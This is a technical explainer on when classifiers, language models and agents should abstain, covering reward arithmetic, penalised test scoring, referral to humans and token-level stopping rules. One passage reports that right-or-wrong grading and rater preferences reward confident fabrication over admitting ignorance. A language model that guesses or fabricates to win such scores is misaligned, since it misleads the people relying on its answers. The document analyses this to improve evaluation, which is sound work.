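Judging from the costs, the left side is the number of errors removed per extra rejection, so $\beta$ is 1 if every extra rejection removes an error and −1 if none does.

With $r = 0.4$, an abstention scores 0.6 less than a correct answer, so abstaining on more questions raises the total reward only if more than 60% of them would have been errors. In the example, going from four abstentions to seven removes 1.3 expected errors, or 43% of the three extra questions, so the reward falls. Going from none to seven removes 4.5 expected errors, or 64%, so the reward rises. The table agrees. The reward at an abstention rate of 0.7 is below the peak but above the 0.515 for never abstaining, so a rate can be well past the best one and still beat never abstaining.

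The same arithmetic can compare two systems. Of the two methods for scoring job interviews described earlier, the more cautious one avoided about 0.13 disagreements per extra abstention. If disagreements count as errors, that method earns more total reward only if an abstention is worth more than about 0.87.

### How the best reward depends on the payoff

Write $J^*(r)$ for the highest reward a system can reach at payoff $r$, and $\alpha^*(r)$ for the abstention rate that reaches it. From the formula for the best gain,

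$$J^*(r) = J(0) + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(r - V, 0)\big], \qquad \frac{dJ^*}{dr} = \alpha^*(r)$$

The slope of the average reward with respect to the abstention payoff $r$ is the abstention rate. If the payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.41, each of the four abstentions in the example earns 0.01 more, so the average reward rises by 0.004. The system may also abstain on a few more cases, but for a tiny rise in payoff, those cases have success probabilities almost equal to $r$, so abstaining on them barely changes the average reward.

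In Chow's 1970 version of this result, the lowest achievable loss at a given rejection penalty is the area under the rejection rate from zero to that penalty. With payoffs, the gain over never abstaining is the area under $\alpha^*$ from 0 to $r$. In the example, the best rate is 0.1 for payoffs from 0.05 to 0.15, 0.2 up to 0.25, 0.3 up to 0.35, and 0.4 above that. The area up to $r = 0.4$ is again 0.08 (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.02).

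A higher payoff can therefore never lower the best abstention rate or the best reward.

| Payoff $r$ | Best abstention rate | Selective accuracy | Best reward | Gain over never abstaining | Gain over the best constant policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.619 | 0.535 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.725 | 0.595 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.838 | 0.695 | 0.180 | 0.095 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.883 | 0.790 | 0.275 | 0.040 |
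| 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.925 | 0.865 | 0.350 | 0.015 |

Selective accuracy rises with the payoff here too. Davidov and colleagues write that a lower payoff gives higher selective accuracy, but this looks like a slip, since a lower payoff means fewer abstentions, and accuracy rises with the abstention rate in their experiments.

The last column compares the system with the better of two policies that need no confidence score: always answering (worth 0.515) and always abstaining (worth $r$). With exact probabilities, the best reward is never below either one, as Davidov and colleagues also prove for their setting. The gain over never abstaining keeps growing with the payoff, even when always abstaining would achieve most of it. At a payoff of 0.85 the gain is 0.350, and choosing which cases to answer accounts for only 0.015 of it. The advantage over the better constant policy is always largest when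 the payoff equals the accuracy without abstention, which in the example is at $r = 0.515$, where the advantage is about 0.13.

In Davidov and colleagues' mathematics tests, their system had a higher estimated reward than both constant policies at every payoff plotted in all four settings, even though it used estimated probabilities.

The best abstention rate can also jump as the reward for abstaining rises. One of Chow's 1970 examples has two equally common classes and a single measurement, spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the first class and from 0.5 to 2.5 for the second. Only the 3/8 of cases with measurements between 0.5 and 1 are ambiguous, and the first class is the right answer for two thirds of them. The best policy is to answer everything if the reward for abstaining is below 2/3, and to abstain on all of the ambiguous cases if it is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, any abstention rate from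 0 to 3/8 gives the same total reward.

In a problem with $n$ classes, the top probability is always at least $1/n$. If the probabilities are exact and abstaining earns less than $1/n$ of the reward for a right answer, every abstention therefore lowers the expected reward. With two classes, total reward falls over the whole range of abstention rates unless abstaining earns more than half the reward for a right answer.

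### What a wrong threshold costs

A wrong threshold puts the system at the wrong point on the reward curve but doesn't change the curve itself. For example, with the squared scores from before and a threshold of 0.4, the system abstains on six questions instead of four, and its reward is 0.575 instead of 0.595.

The loss is small because the curve is flat near its peak. Raising the threshold from $t$ to $t + dt$ changes the reward by $(r - t)f(t)\,dt$, where $f(t)$ is the density of cases at probability $t$ in Hellman and Raviv's notation. A threshold that is off by $\delta$ therefore lowers the reward by about $f\delta^2/2$, so doubling the mistake quadruples the loss. The ten questions have a density of about 1 near 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.005 and one of 0.6 lowers it by 0.02. At a threshold of 0.95, which someone might choose to get the most accurate answers,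 the system answers one question and the reward falls by 0.14.

Distorted probabilities do no harm if they stay on the correct side of the threshold. With a rejection cost of 0.2, Chow's rule depends only on whether the probability of a class is above 0.8, so it makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to learn the decisions directly, without estimating the probabilities.

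### What poor ranking costs

Poor ranking lowers the curve itself. If the system in the example abstains at random, $v$ stays at 0.515, so reward falls in a straight line from 0.515 to 0.4 as the abstention rate rises. At an abstention rate of 0.4, the expected reward is 0.469, which is 0.126 below what correct ranking achieves. It is also below the 0.515 the system gets by never abstaining, which is the highest reward it can get at any threshold.

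Smaller ranking errors can make the reward curve dip and rise again. Suppose the system swaps the scores of two questions, so that the one with a true chance of 0.70 scores 0.35 and the one with a true chance of 0.35 scores 0.70. With a threshold of 0.4, the system drops the 0.70 question and the reward is 0.56. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 recovers most of the loss, giving a reward of 0.59 at an abstention rate of 0.3. But the curve is no longer concave. It falls to 0.54 at a rate of 0.6, rises to 0.545 at 0.7, when the system drops the question with a 0.35 chance, and then falls again. With real scores, a search that stops at the first downturn can therefore miss a higher point at a higher abstention rate.

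The separate thresholds that Fumera and colleagues proposed can correct some ranking errors. In the earlier example, the classifier is right on 90% of the forest images and 60% of the farmland ones. Suppose there are equally many of each and an abstention is worth 0.75. With a single threshold, the average reward is 0.75 whether it keeps all the images or drops them all. Keeping the forest images and dropping the farmland ones raises the average to 0.825.

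## How much is an abstention worth?

Examiners and benchmark designers rarely write down an abstention payoff. They usually give one point for a right answer, nothing for a blank, and a deduction for a wrong answer. The two schemes are the same one on different scales. Start with scores of 1 for right, $r$ for abstaining and 0 for wrong, subtract $r$ from each, and divide by $1-r$:

$$1 \to 1, \qquad r \to 0, \qquad 0 \to -\frac{r}{1-r}$$

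Subtracting the same number from every score and dividing by a positive number can't change which of two policies scores higher, so both scales recommend the same decisions. A deduction of $k$ for a wrong answer corresponds to a payoff of $r = k/(1+k)$ for a blank. With the deduction, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)k$ on average and a blank earns zero, so answering is better exactly when $p$ is above $k/(1+k)$. With a deduction of 1, the best policy is to answer only above 50% confidence, and with a deduction of 3, only above 75%.

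Here are the ten questions from before under several deductions.

| Deduction for a wrong answer | Equivalent payoff $r$ | Questions worth answering | Score per question, answering all | Best score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| ¼ | 0.2 | 8 | 0.394 | 0.419 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.030 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | −0.940 | 0.160 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | −3.850 | 0.050 |

(At a deduction of 9, the question with a 0.90 chance breaks even, so it makes no difference whether the system answers it.)

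On this scale, always abstaining scores 0, so a system with a negative score would do better to abstain on everything. The scale also multiplies every gain by $1/(1-r)$. The gain of 0.08 at a payoff of 0.4 becomes 0.133, and at a payoff of 0.9 any gain becomes ten times as large. Comparing a gain in penalised points with a gain in total reward therefore requires converting one of them first.

### Tests that penalise guessing

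Until 2016 the SAT, an American university admission test, deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a question with five options. A blind guess was therefore worth nothing on average, since 0.2 − 0.8 × ¼ = 0. If the scores are rescaled so that a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, an abstention is worth 0.2. A candidate who could rule out one option had a 0.25 chance of guessing correctly and gained a little on average by guessing.

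*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the vast majority of language model tests score a response as 1 or 0, with no deduction for wrong answers. This always favours guessing over abstaining. Human raters can strengthen the incentive, because they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to an admission of ignorance. If they rate a plausible fabrication above "I don't know", abstaining earns less than guessing at any level of confidence, and a model trained on those ratings learns to guess.

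Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that evaluations state a confidence target in their instructions, such as telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. Earlier evaluations had mostly left the target or the penalty out of their instructions. The paper suggests targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for wrong answers. The middle pair looks like a slip, since a target of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3.

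The ten questions show why the model needs to know the target. A model that assumes a deduction of 1 answers five questions. If the graders deduct 9, it scores −0.60 per question, when it could have scored 0.05. A model that assumes a deduction of 9 answers one question. If the graders deduct 1, it scores 0.09 per question, when it could have scored 0.28. When the prompt states the target, the best behaviour is always to answer if the chance of being right is above the target and otherwise say "I don't know".

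Kalai and colleagues also want confidence targets in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which grades software patches as pass or fail. They expect another specialised hallucination test to help little, because the established tests would still reward guessing.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a guess

One test with a penalty has since become part of a widely followed ranking. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced this test of factual knowledge in *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

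The firm derives two main numbers from these grades, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines. The net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for incorrect ones and leaves abstentions neutral. It runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many incorrect answers as correct ones, so the deduction is 1 and the abstention payoff is 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct:

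$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, meaning that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. In October, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

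These rates can change a lot between releases. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the test. On the new version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Rates can also change with the settings of a single model. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, 8%. A model with a high rate can also have a high net score. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong. Those wrong answers are about 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, nearly the same rate as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

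The models' ranking depends on how many points are deducted for a wrong answer. The table shows estimated scores for four models if each gave the same responses but lost more points for wrong answers. The number of wrong answers is calculated from rounded published figures, so the last column is uncertain by several points.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Net score (deduction of 1) | Deduction of 3 | Deduction of 9 |
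|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58 | 5 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is far ahead when an abstention is worth 0.5 and level with the two Gemini models at 0.75. At 0.9, it would do worse than a model that never answered. These columns are a little unfair to Fable 5.2, since it might abstain far more often if it were told that a wrong answer loses nine points. A test that states its target would show whether it does.

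The same test also counts toward the firm's overall Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. Under this weighting, a model near the top of the ranking can lower its total by getting one more question right. For example, a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions per 100 questions gets 7.9 points for accuracy and 5 × 9/21 = 2.14 for avoiding hallucination, or 10.04 in total. If it answers one of the 9 abstained questions correctly instead, it gets 8.0 and 5 × 8/20 = 2.0, or 10.0. The total falls because the hallucination rate divides the same 12 wrong answers by 20 failures instead of 21. The net score, with its fixed payoff, would rise by one point.

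### When the fallback makes mistakes

All of these schemes give every abstention the same credit. On a test, nobody else answers the questions a system skips, so the examiner can set the credit freely. In practice, those cases often go to a person, and an abstention is worth the value of that person's decision minus the cost of their time. For language models, Jackson and colleagues recommend models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates for work where unanswered questions go to an external tool.

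If the fallback is right on case $x$ with probability $q(x)$ and using it reduces the reward by $c$, the expected reward for abstaining is $r(x) = q(x) - c$. As before, the system should abstain on $x$ when its own chance of being right is below $r(x)$. People often replace $q(x)$ with the fallback's average accuracy, which can be misleading because the cases passed to the fallback are not a representative sample.

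Suppose a system handles 100 cases. It gets 67 of its 70 high-confidence cases right and 18 of its 30 low-confidence cases, or 85 in total. The low-confidence cases could instead go to a person who is right on 80% of all cases and whose time is free. With $r = 0.8$, the person should get 24 of the 30 right, raising the total to 91. But these cases may be hard for people too. If the person gets only 15 of them right, the total is 82, three fewer than without abstention. Their overall accuracy would still be 80% if they got 65 of the other 70 right. Selective accuracy rises from 85% to 96% in either case, so it doesn't show whether abstaining raised or lowered the total.

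Abstaining can still increase the number of right answers if the system refers only the doubtful cases that the person handles better. Suppose 10 of the 30 are of a kind the system has never seen, and the person gets 9 of them right. The other 20 are ambiguous, and the person gets only 6 of those right. The system is right on 60% of each kind. If it refers only the unfamiliar cases, the total is 67 right answers on the other cases, 12 on the ambiguous ones and 9 on the unfamiliar ones, or 88. Never abstaining gives 85, and referring all 30 gives 82. The confidence score is the same for both kinds of doubtful case, so the system also needs an estimate of where the person does better.

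The average payoff also changes with the abstention rate, and it can go either way. If the person finds the same cases hard as the system does, the first abstentions are worth the least, and the average rises as easier cases join them. Workload pushes it down, because the same staff have less time for each case. In that situation an extra abstention also lowers the worth of all the others, and the slope of total reward becomes

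$$\frac{dJ}{d\alpha} = r(\alpha) + \alpha\, r'(\alpha) - v$$

where the middle term is negative. Say the payoff in the ten-question example is 0.6 when staff are idle and falls by 0.05 for each additional question they take on, so that $r(\alpha) = 0.6 - 0.5\alpha$. Total reward then peaks at 0.605 with three abstentions. Someone who measured the payoff during a quiet trial would set the threshold at 0.6 and abstain on six questions. The payoff would by then have fallen to 0.3, and the reward would be 0.515, exactly what the system earns by never abstaining.

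Studies of referral often don't count the errors made by whoever handles the referred cases. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) trained two models to sort 917 images of single cervical cells into normal and abnormal. Averaging the two models' probabilities let the system answer 72.8% of cases without error, compared with 18.3% for the better single model. That is a large improvement in ranking, but it doesn't measure how well specialists would read the other 27.2% (about 249 images), which include every case the averaged models got wrong. A specialist who misread 5% of those images would make about 12 errors. The averaged models missed 14 abnormal cells when they answered every case, not counting any false alarms. Whether referral helps much therefore depends on how well specialists read the referred images, and the paper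 mentions that observers in this field don't always agree.

### How people respond to an abstention

A person's accuracy may also depend on being told that the system abstained. Jabbour and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians who diagnosed and chose treatments for hospital patients. The clinicians' accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions, and 64% when the AI abstained instead. The 95% confidence intervals extend about ten points on each side, so the difference between 64% and 66% could easily be chance.

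The kind of mistake changed more than the number of mistakes. Compared with clinicians who had no AI, those who learned that the AI had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments. Some may have read the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. If a missed treatment does more harm than an unnecessary one, the 64% overstates what an abstention is worth, and a clinic can't work out the payoff of an abstention from how its doctors perform without the system.

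The usual scoring gives a wrong answer 0, which assumes that nobody catches the error. In the study, clinicians were still right 56% of the time after seeing a wrong prediction and 64% of the time when the model abstained. Abstaining therefore gained 8 percentage points rather than the 64 that the usual scoring implies.

The people a system judges can also respond to abstention. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies applicants who can spend resources to make themselves look better than they are. The system loses 1 for each mistake and a fixed amount for each abstention, to cover things like manual checks. In the paper's worked case, true quality is spread evenly from −2 to 2, and anyone above 0 deserves to pass. Let $K < 2$ be the largest distance that an applicant finds it worthwhile to fake.

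If the system never abstains, everyone from $-K$ to 0 fakes their way up to the pass mark, and the expected loss is $K/4$. Now suppose it abstains on anyone who appears to be within $K/2$ of the mark. Applicants then have to reach $K/2$ to pass, which is too far for anyone below $-K/2$, so half of the fakers give up and the loss halves to $K/8$. Everyone who started in the abstention zone moves to its upper edge, so the abstention rate is zero. No payoff per abstention could therefore capture the benefit of being able to abstain. Qualified applicants just above the pass mark are worse off, since they now have to exaggerate too.

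Alkarmi and colleagues prove that even with such applicants, the best abstention rule never does worse than never abstaining, whatever an abstention costs.

### A payoff that follows the patient

In medicine it may be impossible to mark a decision right or wrong, because a doctor who gives a patient a drug never sees how the patient would have done without it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses past data to find rules for assigning treatments. It credits an abstention with the average of the patient's expected outcomes with and without treatment, plus a fixed bonus $p$. An abstention is therefore worth slightly more than a coin flip between the two options, and its value differs from patient to patient.

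With a bonus of 0.1, an abstention is worth 0.75 for a patient whose chance of recovery is 0.70 with the drug and 0.60 without it. For a much sicker patient, with chances of 0.20 and 0.10, an abstention is worth 0.25. In both cases abstaining beats giving the drug by 0.05. With a constant payoff of 0.5, the system would treat the first patient and abstain on the second, although the drug makes the same difference to both. Under the scheme of Sawarni and colleagues, the system should abstain whenever the chances of recovery under the two options differ by less than $2p$, whatever the patient's general health.

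With two classes and answers scored only as right or wrong, a coin flip has an expected score of one half on every case. Their scheme then gives a constant payoff of $0.5 + p$ for abstaining.

The bonus also affects how much data the method needs. Their algorithm uses half of the data to find the best treatment rule and collect others that do nearly as well. On the other half, it chooses among versions of these rules that abstain wherever they disagree with the best one. With $n$ patients, the upper bound on the shortfall against the best rule that never abstains shrinks in proportion to $1/(pn)$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ when there is no bonus, ignoring logarithmic factors. The faster rate counts the bonus as part of the reward, so it depends on the doctor who takes over doing better than a coin flip. Otherwise, $p$ is zero and the slower rate applies.

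### Agents that can quit

An agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, can abstain by quitting. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models in ToolEmu, which simulates tools such as email and banking. When the models were explicitly told to quit if unsure, their safety ratings rose by an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, and by 0.64 for the proprietary models. Helpfulness fell by 0.03. On those averages, quitting is worthwhile unless a point of helpfulness is worth more than about 13 points of safety. The exact ratio is not very reliable because language models also produce ToolEmu's ratings, but the safety gain would exceed the helpfulness loss even if the ratio were far off.

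Most agent benchmarks give no credit for quitting. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects, an agent can call a tool to give up, but the prompt allows this only for impossible tasks and includes the instruction "Do not use it to escape difficulty."

AutomationBench-AA, another of the firm's tests, has agents work through 657 office workflows in simulated business software. An agent that breaks a rule scores 0 for the task. Otherwise it scores the share of the objectives it has completed. An agent that declines a dangerous task at the start therefore scores 0, the same as if it had broken a rule. Stopping is worth more as the work proceeds. An agent that has met 60% of the objectives keeps 0.6 if it stops. If a single remaining step would either complete the task or break a rule, continuing raises the agent's expected score only if its chance of success is above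 60%. At 90% complete, the chance must be above 90%.

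## What is gained by letting a language model stop partway through an answer?

So far each case has involved a single decision to answer or abstain. But a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a system can also stop partway. Abstaining before the first token takes almost no computing, but the system has only the question to go on. If it waits until the last token, it can use the whole answer but saves no computing. Davidov and colleagues analysed systems that monitor the answer as it grows and may abandon it at any token.

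### Writing as a series of decisions

They treat text generation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made one after another. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token. The reward is 0 until the model ends its answer, when it becomes 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Davidov and colleagues add an abstain action, available at every token, which ends the process and pays $r$. (Their general version also penalises a model for drifting away from a reference model. They set this penalty to zero when they test total reward.)

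The value function $V_t$ is the probability that the final answer will be right, given the prompt and the first $t$ tokens, if the model continues without abstaining. Under the first-crossing rule, the model stops and abstains the first time $V_t$ falls below $r$, the reward for abstaining. For example, if $r = 0.4$ and $V_t$ drops from 0.45 to 0.38 at token 120, the model stops there.

This rule compares abstaining now with committing to finish the answer. But a system that writes one more token can still abstain later, so continuing can be worth more than $V_t$. Taking this into account, Davidov and colleagues derive that an optimal system abstains exactly when the expected reward from writing one more token and then following its own abstention policy is below $r$. This condition is awkward to apply because the policy appears in its own definition, so they use the base model's $V_t$ instead.

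In their appendix, they argue that the first-crossing rule still meets the condition. The argument seems to fail because it sets the reward for continuing to zero, on the assumption that the rule has already abstained. By their own lemma, the rule earns at least $r$ on average from any unfinished state. So if there is no penalty for tokens, writing one more token can lower the expected reward only if that token might end the answer.

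### One hundred attempts

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at equally hard questions, each with a 0.62 chance of success at the start, and an abstention is worth 0.4. Halfway through, 70 attempts have a 0.8 chance of success and 30 have a 0.2 chance, so 56 of the first group and 6 of the second end up right. Suppose also that the value function is perfect, so that it gives a finished answer a value of 1 or 0, because the full text determines whether the answer is right.

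| Policy | Abstentions | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Total reward per attempt | Share of text written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 0 | 62 | 38 | 0.620 | 100% |
| Check once, halfway | 30 | 56 | 14 | 0.680 | 85% |
| First-crossing rule | 44 | 56 | 0 | 0.736 | 85% |
| Check once, at the end | 38 | 62 | 0 | 0.772 | 100% |

A check on the prompt alone would change nothing here, since 0.62 is above 0.4. The first-crossing rule abandons the 30 poor attempts halfway and rejects the 14 failures among the promising ones at the end. It earns more than the halfway check but less than a single check at the end, because six of the attempts it abandons would have succeeded.

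### What the proofs cover

The first-crossing rule does at least as well on average as never abstaining, because it abstains only where the chance of success is below $r$. Davidov and colleagues prove this for any base model, provided the value function is exact. They also bound the gain by a linear function of the abstention rate, under a smoothness assumption.

Their comparison with a single check at a fixed position $k$ includes a correction:

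$$J_{\text{first crossing}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{check at } k} - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\text{stopped before } k\}\cdot\max(V_k - r,\,0)\big]$$

The last term, the recovery term, covers the attempts that the first-crossing rule abandoned before $k$ but whose value would have climbed back above $r$ by $k$. In the example, six of the 30 abandoned attempts would have reached a value of 1 by the end, each 0.6 above the payoff. The recovery term is therefore 6 × 0.6 / 100 = 0.036, which is the gap between 0.772 and 0.736.

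The recovery term is zero for a check on the prompt, because nothing can stop before that, so the first-crossing rule always does at least as well as a prompt check. For later positions, Davidov and colleagues show that the term vanishes if no attempt that falls below $r$ can be back above it by position $k$. This may hold for some early positions, but it can't hold to the end unless the abandoned attempts had no chance of being right. One in five attempts with a value of 0.2 will turn out right, for example, and those must rise back above $r$ at some point.

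Middling success rates seem to be common. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) ran two small open models from the Gemma-4 and Ministral-3 families on competition mathematics and repeatedly sampled how attempts turned out. In 148 intermediate states, one to three of the first four tries succeeded. After eight tries, 55 of those states still had three to five successes.

Davidov and colleagues also prove that the first-crossing rule is the best of all abstention policies when the base model is optimal. This theorem does not support stopping partway through an answer. An optimal model here always picks a text with the highest possible reward, so its chance of success never changes as it writes. If that chance is below $r$, it is below $r$ before the first token, so every abstention happens at the start. With right-or-wrong scoring, the rule abstains only on questions that no text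 could answer correctly. On an ordinary mathematics problem some text is correct, so an optimal model would write a correct one and the rule would never abstain.

### Why waiting can only help

Under the base model, the value function $V_t$ is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next token equals its current value. This is because $V_t$ is by definition an average over everything the model might write next. If a value of 0.5 is equally likely to move to 0.3 or 0.7, the average is still 0.5.

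Waiting lets the system decide after learning more, even though it doesn't raise the expected value. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proves this fair-game property for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one partway through, and warns against concluding that waiting gains nothing. Similarly, a share price can be a fair game, yet an option to buy the share is still worth money.

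A later check never has a lower expected reward than an earlier one, as long as no answer has ended in between. This follows from a step in Davidov and colleagues' proof. Given the text up to position $k$, a check there has an expected reward equal to the larger of $r$ and $V_k$. The values $V_k$ spread out as the answer grows, which never lowers the average of the larger of $r$ and $V_k$. For a poor attempt in the example, abstaining halfway gives a reward of 0.4, while waiting until the end gives 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.4 otherwise, an average of 0.52. The best time to check is therefore just before the end. In the example, this check gains 0.152, which is the upper limit given earlier, 0.4 times the error rate of 0.38.

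A simpler argument works even with a poor value function. Any system that stops early could instead write every answer in full, record where it would have stopped, and abstain at the end on the answers it would have abandoned. Its abstentions, selective accuracy and total reward would be the same, and it could also use the rest of each answer to decide better. Monitoring an answer as it is written can improve accuracy, but stopping early only saves tokens.

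### Putting a price on tokens

In Davidov and colleagues' framework, an abstention earns a reward of $r$ whether it comes at the first token or the thousandth. Saving computation is a main motive for their method, but the reward doesn't include it.

Stopping early can be better than checking at the end if the reward includes a penalty for the tokens generated. In the example, let the penalty for a full answer be $c$, measured as a fraction of the reward for a right answer. The first-crossing rule earns $0.736 - 0.85c$ and the check at the end earns $0.772 - c$, so stopping early is better once $c$ is above 0.24. Above about 0.395, not starting is better than either. If the check at the end is perfect, finishing an attempt is worth $r + V(1-r)$ before subtracting the penalty for the remaining tokens, so the system should abandon the attempt only if $V(1-r)$ is less than that penalty. With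 $r = 0.4$ and a remaining penalty of 0.05, it should stop when $V$ falls below about 0.08, which is far below the abstention reward of 0.4.

Shaikh puts an explicit price on each token. If the system had to choose between handing over now and finishing without any later check, it should hand over when its chance of success is below

$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L}$$

where $q$ is the stronger model's accuracy, $\gamma$ the cost of handing over, $L$ the loss from a wrong answer, $\kappa$ the price of a token and $T-t$ the number of tokens left. If tokens are free, this is the first-crossing rule with a payoff of $q - \gamma/L$. With 0.05 left to pay, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.45, whereas a perfect final check lowers it to 0.08. The best threshold depends on how much the rest of the text will reveal. Shaikh computes it by working backwards from the last token, and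 proves that the best policy is a threshold that varies with position. The proof assumes that the signals at different tokens are independent once the outcome is given, which is unrealistic for text, as Shaikh acknowledges.

*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri et al., 2026) proves a related result for systems that stop reasoning early to give an answer rather than to abstain. Even if the chance of a right answer is known exactly, the best fixed threshold on it can be worse than the optimal policy by an arbitrarily large factor. This is because two partial answers with the same chance of being right may differ in how much further reasoning would help, and a fixed threshold treats them the same.

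The benefit of stopping may also depend on how much of the answer is complete. Davidov and colleagues note that a nearly solved question can be worth finishing at moderate confidence. Progress matters most when the fallback is another try by the same model. Bulut compared continuing a long partial answer with starting again, giving both the same total number of tokens. Continuing succeeded more often in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison, with a median advantage of 0.31 in the success rate. Giving the restart more tokens usually closed the gap, so the advantage of continuing came mostly from work already done.

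### Training a probe to estimate the value function

$V_t$ is not directly available, so Davidov and colleagues estimate it with a probe on the language model's internal activations (its "hidden states"). The probe is a two-layer neural network with roughly 10,000 parameters, while the language model has billions.

Training takes three steps:

1. The language model writes full answers to a set of problems, and a checker marks each answer right or wrong.
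2. Every token position in an answer gets the same label, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. The probe learns to predict the label from the hidden state at each position, using cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily.

The labels are crude, since a correct opening gets a 0 if the model makes a mistake later. But the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average label among answers that share the same beginning, and that average is the value function. If 30% of answers with a given beginning turn out right, the best prediction there is 0.3. Davidov and colleagues prove this assuming the probe is flexible enough to represent the true function. In practice, few answers share a long beginning, so the probe has to generalise from similar hidden states.

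A more direct method is to cut an answer off at some point, let the model finish it many times and count the successes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains probes on success rates measured this way as well as on final labels. The method takes a lot of compute, and its estimates are noisy when there are few continuations. Bulut points out that a state with a true success rate of 0.5 gives at least three successes in four tries 31% of the time.

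The trained probe runs at every token. To reach a chosen abstention rate, the system scores each answer by the probe's lowest estimate at any token, as described earlier.

### Results on mathematics problems

Davidov and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from OlympiadBench.

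The first-crossing rule was compared with six baselines, which were three other ways of scoring an answer, each applied both to the prompt alone and after a fixed number of tokens (20 on GSM8K and 100 on OlympiadBench). The first was a probe of the same design trained for a single position. The second asked the model whether it could answer the question correctly and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The third fine-tuned the model to output a special token indicating whether to abstain.

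| Problems and model | Abstention rate | Accuracy without abstention | Best baseline at a fixed token | First-crossing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-3 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.871 | 0.975 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.885 | 0.990 |
| OlympiadBench, Phi-3 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The last three columns give selective accuracy. On OlympiadBench, the best baselines that used only the prompt reached 0.34 for Phi-3 and 0.69 for Qwen2.5. The first-crossing rule had the highest selective accuracy at every abstention rate, for both models and both problem sets. It also had the highest estimated total reward.

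The large gains in accuracy come with a large loss of right answers. At an abstention rate of 0.9, Phi-3 correctly answers 6.4% of all OlympiadBench problems, compared with 16% when it always answers. By the formula for total reward, abstaining at this rate increases the reward if an abstention is worth more than about 0.11. For Qwen2.5, the share of right answers falls from 43% to 9.1%, and an abstention has to be worth more than about 0.38 for the reward to increase.

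None of the six baselines waits until the end of the answer to decide whether to abstain. Davidov and colleagues explain that in mathematics and programming a checker can find errors afterwards, so the challenge is to find them early enough to save tokens. But the theory predicts that stopping early loses reward compared with checking at the end. The paper's results therefore show that monitoring an answer throughout is better than checking once near the beginning, but not how much accuracy is lost by stopping early rather than at the end.

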